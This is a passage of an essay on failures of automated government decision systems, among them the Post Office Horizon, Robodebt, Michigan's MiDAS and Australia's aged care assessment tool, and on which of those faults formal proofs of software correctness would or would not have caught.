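```

An accountant checking these entries would have found that they added up and that £24,000 was missing. To discover the error, someone had to compare the entries with the cash that arrived, or know that the software could duplicate a delivery.

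English law made that knowledge especially important. Until April 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government. The Commission thought that the requirement was impractical for increasingly complex systems and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise.

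The presumption that a computer was working properly is reasonable for a shop's till receipt that nobody disputes. But subpostmasters saw only their branch terminal, while Fujitsu held the records of known faults. They needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, and often had to show that a fault was likely before they could get the records that might contain that evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

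The evidence came out in Bates v Post Office, a civil case that about 550 subpostmasters brought jointly. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its faults had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, so an entry in the accounts did not prove that the subpostmaster had made it. A trace is useful evidence only if it shows who made each entry and nobody can alter it unnoticed.

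The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's faults and disclose them to the defendants. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute. The statute uses criteria such as the type and date of the offence and whether the branch used Horizon, so, as with the declaration on Robodebt's debts, nobody has to establish what happened in each branch. The government accepted that some guilty people would benefit, because otherwise hundreds of innocent people would have had to wait for individual appeals.

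Quashing the convictions did not change the presumption. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it. A return to the old requirement could force prosecutors to prove that every breath-testing device and mobile phone had worked. The ministry therefore suggested distinguishing evidence that software generates from material that a device records, such as a photograph or a text message. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had earlier proposed requiring a party that relies on a system to disclose the system's known faults and how changes to its software are managed. Such disclosure would have helped Misra more directly than an assurance that the computer usually worked.

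### Australia's planned framework

The Royal Commission's call for a consistent law on automated decisions has led to a consultation, a set of narrower duties and a government promise. The proposed scope is much wider than the AI Act's. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) states that relatively simple rule-based systems do most of the federal government's automated decision-making, and includes them alongside machine learning. The department found 46 provisions in federal statutes that allow automated decisions, with varying safeguards.

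It is not settled whether the framework should cover only final decisions. Software can determine a fact, such as the amount of a debt, that leaves an official with little real choice. The department suggested that a step with such a large effect on the result may need the same safeguards as the decision itself. A broad definition would cover such steps, but it could also burden agencies with duties for routine steps that affect nobody's rights.

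The options for safeguards include publishing business rules, assessing risks before a system starts, and monitoring it afterwards. The Attorney-General's Department accepts that complaints and appeals alone come too late, because they stopped Robodebt only after it had harmed many people. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), the department's summary of the responses, reports that people asked for clear explanations, review rights and staff who could replace incorrect decisions.

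In July 2026 the Australian Government listed the framework in its *AI Consumer safety priorities* and put the Attorney-General in charge. The announcement included no draft law or deadline.

OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, requires legislation to expressly authorize a computer to make decisions under a statute before it can do so. The payment cancellations showed that this authority does not make the software's rule lawful.

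From 10 December 2026, government agencies and many businesses will also have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use for significant decisions, and what kinds of decisions those are. This new duty applies to ordinary software even where a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), acknowledges in *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) that the duty does not require anyone to notify people of a decision, and gives them no right to contest it or ask for information about it. Western Australia's privacy law goes further. Since July 2026, it has required the organisations it covers to notify people of significant automated decisions and let them request human intervention.

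Even general disclosure would be an improvement. In October 2025 the OAIC checked 23 federal agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Only 17 per cent disclosed their use of automated decisions in the information they must publish about their work. For 74 per cent, the OAIC could not tell from public sources whether they used automation.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a more demanding bill on 7 September 2026. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as disclosure, a right to fast review, and human oversight of high-risk decisions with the power to override them. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that the bill would generally prohibit automating discretion and would let the Ombudsman audit systems. The bill reached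 its second reading, an early stage of debate, on the day she introduced it. It needs support from the governing Labor Party, which has a majority in the lower house.

### Who can change the result

Chaney's main example was an aged care system that already met some of the usual transparency demands. Since 1 November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government-funded help older Australians receive at home. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* calls it a rules-based algorithm. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) publicly identifies both the automated decision and the section of the law under which it is made.

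A trained assessor still meets the older person and enters the answers, but can no longer override the algorithm's result. A Senate inquiry heard that the government decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove that power, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Even if the department kept a perfect record of the answers and reran the algorithm after every complaint, it would get the same result, and an assessor convinced that the result was wrong could do nothing about it. Arkansas had put its nurses in a similar position with its formula for care hours.

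Reconstructing a decision, which requires the data, the rules and perhaps a programmer, is different from answering for it. Someone can answer for a decision only if they have a duty to explain why the result is right for the person affected and the power to replace it if it is not. A record can help them explain or correct the decision, but it cannot give them the duty or the power to do so.

Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents aged care providers, collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers have an interest in higher funding and the examples are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate the error rate. They were serious enough for the Ombudsman to open an investigation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission supported in *Commissioners welcome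 Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*.

The Senate voted to restore the assessors' power and to allow backdated reassessments, but by August 2026 the bill had stalled in the lower house, Aged Care Insite reported. The government proposed a narrower change that would permit intervention when a result is "clearly incorrect", according to Ageing Australia. That might help someone whom the tool places several levels too low, but it might not help someone just below a boundary, because a small error is harder to call "clearly incorrect" even when it means much less care.

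Giving assessors back a broad power to override the formula would bring back the inconsistency that fixed formulas such as Arkansas's avoid. An agency could limit this by requiring written reasons for each override and having someone review them. Frequent overrides for the same reason would suggest that the rule needs changing, which an assessor cannot do alone.

Bodies outside the agency also need enough capacity to hear complaints. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) says that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A right to review is worth less to someone who must live on the reduced amount for months while waiting for a hearing. Correcting a faulty rule for everyone it affects would also spare these bodies from hearing the same complaint thousands of times.

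## Which failures a proof would have caught

Nobody had formally verified any of the failed government systems in the earlier sections. Some of their faults were ordinary programming errors that a proof would have exposed, so a supporter of proof-based AI would be partly right to object that these systems show only what happens without proofs. Evidence about the other faults has to come from verified software, which several teams have searched for remaining bugs.

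### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that store data across several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof. The team read the code, simulated network and disk failures, and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before saving the new one |
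| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true |
| The proved protocols | 0 | None |

The protocols, which keep the computers consistent with each other, are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common in mature unverified systems. The only bugs they found were in connecting parts, which were typically just a few hundred lines of code.

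One of the specification bugs resembles a fault in the Post Office's Horizon system, which recorded one £8,000 cash delivery four times. A computer that receives no reply may send its request again, so a server must recognise the repeat and not carry it out twice. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the property part of what they had promised. A proof would have exposed the Horizon fault only if the specification had required the software to count each delivery once.

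Tests of compilers gave a similar result. In 2011, computer scientists at the University of Utah published tests of 11 C compilers, using a tool called Csmith that writes random programs. They found bugs in all 11. CompCert, whose central translation steps have a machine-checked proof, had six bugs that produced wrong code, all in an unverified part that processes the program first. Another problem arose because CompCert's formal model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no errors in the proved optimisation steps, although every other compiler had errors in the equivalent steps. In *Trust, But Verify*, Regehr still recommends testing proved code independently.

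In a more recent case, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then ran 105 million tests on the library. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find one fault in an unverified part that reads archive files and another in the software that runs Lean programs.

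These results are strong evidence that proofs work for the parts they cover. They also suggest that the remaining errors occur mostly where the proved part depends on something outside it. A server depends mainly on a network, which can lose, delay, repeat or reorder messages, and engineers can list these failures. A benefit program depends on employers' returns, address registers and people's replies to letters, which can be wrong in many more ways.

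### The VIPER dispute

Britain had a public dispute over what a proof covered more than 30 years ago. In 1986 a government advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually become mandatory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people, according to MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*. Researchers at a Ministry of Defence laboratory were then developing VIPER, a microprocessor for uses such as aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems. They planned to prove that four increasingly detailed descriptions of the chip agreed:

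```
A   What each instruction should do
B   The steps that carry out each instruction
C   The main components and what each one does
D   The individual logic gates
```

By January 1987, Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge had a machine-checked proof linking A and B, with more than a million inference steps. Cohn then tried to link A and C, but stopped in 1988 after more than seven million steps and left the proof unfinished. The laboratory had checked C against D by simulation and by working through cases. Meanwhile, the ministry was licensing the technology, and the technical press described the chip as mathematically proved to be free of design faults.

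Cohn worried that words such as "proof" and "verification" gave a false sense of security. No proof could show that A matched the designers' intentions or that the physical chip matched D, even if the chain from A to D were complete.

NASA commissioned a review from Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, whose firm was developing its own verified chip. They accepted only the link between A and B as a formal proof. They concluded that the rest of the design had been "intensively simulated and informally checked". MacKenzie notes that others would consider their standard too strict, since most published mathematics does not spell out every step either.

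VIPER's first commercial user, an Australian rail-signalling company, threatened legal action in 1990, according to *User Threatens Court Action Over MoD Chip* (1990). In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had licensed VIPER software, sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation of the chip's capabilities and market. The ministry denied the claims. Charter stopped trading that May and dropped the case, according to a newspaper article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), so no court ruled on what counts as a proof. Charter also had problems besides the proof, since VIPER was slow and sold poorly, and the ministry had declined to renew other contracts with the firm.

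Nobody had found a bug in the VIPER chip, and it may have been sound, but its sellers claimed more proof than they had. Robodebt's averaging, by contrast, worked as designed but had no basis in law.

A proof certificate would settle much of such a dispute today, because a buyer could run a checker and see exactly which statement it had confirmed. But checkers can have bugs. In August 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reported a flaw that had let a false proof pass both Lean's own checker and an independent one. The flaw was fixed within days. The next month, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) described a different fault that also made a false proof appear valid. In that case, Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one, but someone refused a benefit would need an expert to read such a list.

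### The government cases

The table below shows whether each of two proofs would have caught each fault. The first would compare the program with the agency's own specification, the instructions the programmers worked from. The second would compare it with a faithful formal version of the law, which someone would have had to write. "Passes" means the proof would have succeeded and missed the fault, "fails" means the attempt would have exposed it, and a question mark means the answer is uncertain.

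| Fault | Where it entered | Proof against agency's specification | Proof against the law | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: averaged income | Policy | Passes | Fails | In-house lawyers before the launch, then tribunals and courts |
| Robodebt: deleted declared income | Code | Fails? | Fails? | Scrutiny after the launch |
| Michigan: treated silence as fraud | Specification | Passes | Fails | Appeal judges, staff and federal officials |
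| Michigan: lost records | Data | Passes? | Passes? | Appeal hearings and reporters |
| Arkansas: "no foot problems" | Choice of questions | Passes | Unclear | Recipients and their lawyers |
| Arkansas: miscoded cerebral palsy | Code | Fails | Unclear | A lawsuit |
| Colorado: invented limits | Specification or code | Unclear | Fails | Unclear |
| Tennessee: missing disability data | Data and design | Unclear | Fails? | Appeals and lawyers' letters |
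| Universal Credit: two paydays in one period | Regulations | Passes | Passes | Claimants in court |
| Australia: automatic cancellations | Change in the law | Passes | Fails? | Outside lawyers working on something else |
| South Africa: deposits counted as income | Regulations | Passes | Passes? | Campaigners in court |
| Horizon: duplicated deliveries | Code | Fails? | No statute to compare | Subpostmasters and a civil trial |

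Robodebt's averaging is among the clearest failures a proof would have caught. A solver could find a counterexample with only two fortnights, one in which a person earns A$2,000 and one in which they earn nothing and receive benefit. As in Robin Tate's case, averaging would reduce the benefit by A$510, although the law would not reduce it at all. Officials could have made the proof succeed by assuming steady earnings, but the Ombudsman or a tribunal could then have seen that assumption in the theorem.

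Michigan's rule would have failed for a similar reason. Proving that silence showed an intention to mislead would have required assuming that only dishonest people leave the agency's letters unanswered, and few officials would have wanted to sign off on that assumption.

An attempt to prove that Colorado's program followed the law would also have exposed its invented limits, because any breast cancer patient who met the legal conditions but had savings above the limit is a counterexample. It is unclear whether an attempt to prove that the program matched its specification would have exposed them, because published accounts do not show whether analysts wrote the limits into the specification or programmers added them later.

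The entry for Australia's cancellations is uncertain because a formal version of the law that listed only the permitted outcomes would have missed the fault, as the earlier example showed. Someone would also have had to update that version when the law changed.

Tennessee's system could lawfully refuse people only after ruling out every category of eligibility. If it treated an empty disability field as "not disabled", a proof that it had ruled out every category would have failed, unless the proof assumed that records were complete. But Michael Hill's record put him in the wrong category, and a proof that assumed the record was correct would not have caught the error. Michigan's lost records are a similar case, although a specification for the data transfer might have exposed the loss.

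The miscoded cerebral palsy rule in Arkansas is the best example of a fault that an ordinary correctness proof would have caught, because the program did not match a written formula. A proof might not have caught the formula's failure to account for diabetes, because a vendor had installed the wrong version of the software. The proof would have helped only if it covered the version in use.

Formal tools are good at finding coding faults, including some that a lawyer comparing rules with a statute would miss. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a check that searched a model of payment software for sequences of events leading to an error. The check found seven gaps in how the software handled failed or partial payments. When the researchers ran the real code with a simulated payment service, it charged $16.80 for orders costing $21.80 and marked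 them as paid.

A proof that the software followed the law would probably have missed four of the faults. The Court of Appeal held that Universal Credit's software followed the regulations. The proof would have failed under the lower court's reading, so its result depended on a dispute that judges did not settle until 2020. South Africa's regulations authorised the bank checks, and the court rejected them on constitutional grounds that would be very hard to formalise. The Arkansas court ruled on public notice and identified no legal standard for the right number of hours, so there might have been nothing to check the formula against. The facts in Michigan's lost records would also have been missing from the proof.

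A proof against the agency's specification would have exposed one of the 12 faults with reasonable certainty and probably two more. A proof against the law would have exposed three, including Robodebt's averaging, and probably three more. The table is not a random sample, because testing catches many coding errors before they harm anyone. The faults that reach a court or a public inquiry are therefore more likely to be errors in the rules.

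The second kind of proof requires writing the law formally, and much of its benefit could come from that step. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an ongoing effort to prove the safety of widely used code. The effort has found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it has found missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation, partly because writing specifications forced the researchers to state exactly what each function required. Someone who wrote Colorado's eligibility rules from the statute would have found no source for the limits, much as the French researchers noticed a missing exception while encoding the relevant article of law.

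To save work, agencies might use a program's existing test code as the definition of correct behaviour. *Pre-QED* (2026) presents a method that does this and proves that the program never crashes or fails a check on any input below a set size, which covers far more inputs than running the tests. But the tests for Australia's payment software contained the outdated rule, so a proof based on them would have certified the unlawful cancellations.

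### Caseworkers and learned risk models

Replacing software with people does not correct a bad rule if they have to apply it. Australian staff averaged incomes by hand before Robodebt went online, and Michigan's investigators could use the same logic trees as MiDAS. Michigan later reversed a smaller share of the findings investigators had handled than of those the computer had made alone, but it had not assigned the cases at random. Deloitte's error rate for manual data processing does not cover judgements about entitlement. The government cases therefore give no fair estimate of how often caseworkers using their own judgement would have been wrong.

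American welfare offices also treated people badly before automation. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes caseworkers searching recipients' homes and asking intrusive questions because officials presumed that poor people cheat. Gilman writes that before the pandemic, most supposed fraud was either honest mistakes or theft by others in the system, such as caseworkers.

Human and software errors are also distributed differently. Suppose 10,000 people qualify for Ada Hale's heating supplement. One office wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, or 500 people, at random. Another uses a program that wrongly refuses everyone with a live-in carer, which is also 500 people. If everyone refused applies again, the first office will refuse about 25 of them and the program will refuse all 500.

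A mistake in the program is easier to fix once someone discovers it. Correcting the rule once allows all 500 people to be paid, and a search for claims with two residents will narrow down who is owed arrears. The first office has to reopen every refusal, because nothing distinguishes the wrong ones from the right ones. Real caseworkers' errors are less random, since prejudice or a misleading manual can affect one group repeatedly. But such a pattern is harder to prove than an error in a line of code, and retraining staff takes longer than changing the line.

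The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to estimate which childcare benefit claims were likely to be wrong or fraudulent, and selected claims for closer checks on that basis. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. The model did not calculate what parents owed. Many of the ruinous debts came from a strict reading of the law, under which parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. A proof that officials had applied this reading correctly would not have prevented those debts. The highest administrative court abandoned the reading in 2019.

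It is hard to say what a proof that a risk score is correct would even mean, because no statute defines the right score for a claim. A narrower property is easier to state. If f is the model, x is everything else in the record, and a and b are two nationalities, an agency could require:

f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every x

A model that gives weight to nationality fails this test. Deleting the nationality field would make it pass, but the model could still treat people of different nationalities differently by using related information, such as their address.

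Fixed rules were much easier to challenge, as the early criticism of Robodebt's averaging showed. Gilman argues that people cannot meaningfully contest a fraud model when they do not know what data it uses or how. Gilman also cites studies showing that these systems wrongly accuse Black, Brown and other marginalised claimants at higher rates.

Agencies have a reason to look for patterns that fixed rules miss. Gilman reports an official estimate that thieves took $100 billion to $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 per cent of the total paid. Criminal groups used stolen identities and automated programs to file claims in several states. A false claim of this kind can satisfy every eligibility rule, and a proof would then confirm that the agency should pay it. A learned model could help agencies choose which claims to examine, but a high score is not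 evidence that a particular person intended fraud.

### Better ways to review specifications

If a proof is only as good as its specification, agencies need people who can spot a bad specification. In the Catala experiment, most of the law students who were willing to certify the tax code had missed its error. Two methods might catch more errors than reading alone.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend deliberately damaging a program and verifying it again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require the part they removed, as with IronFleet's seven lines. In Hale's case, an engineer could delete the income test and confirm that the proof fails. But this method would not reveal the missing exception for carers, because the program has no line about carers to delete.

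The other method translates a formal policy into something easier to read. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool for cloud access policies, the rules that determine who can open which files on a company's rented servers. The tool, PolicySummarizer, first derives an exact description of every file that a policy makes accessible. This can run to thousands of characters, so a language model shortens it. The tool then measures how well the short version matches the exact one:

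similarity = files in both descriptions ÷ files in either description

If the similarity is below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the exact description instead. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a perfect match for high-stakes reviews. The same method can describe what changes between two versions of a policy.

They tested the tool on 41 graduate students and software engineers, who reviewed policies first in their original form and then with the tool:

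| Task | Original form | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| List everything that a policy allows | 61.0% | 100% |
| Give an example of unintended access | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Identify access that a change added | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| Identify access that a change removed | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The last two tasks were hard because the versions looked different but allowed exactly the same access. Many participants reported changes that did not exist. The improvement on the second task was not statistically significant.

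Everyone used the tool second, so some of the gain could come from seeing the policies again. Vatsa and colleagues estimated that practice alone would have raised correct answers on the last task from 16 to at most about 28. They observed 38, so practice is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. But the experiment covered only two scenarios, and none of the participants was reviewing benefit law.

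Whenever a benefits agency changes a coded rule, it could use a similar tool to list the kinds of claimant who would gain or lose. Policy staff could then check those groups against the statute without reading code. This comparison would not have exposed Australia's payment cancellations, because the law changed but the coded rule did not, so there was no second version of the rule to compare.
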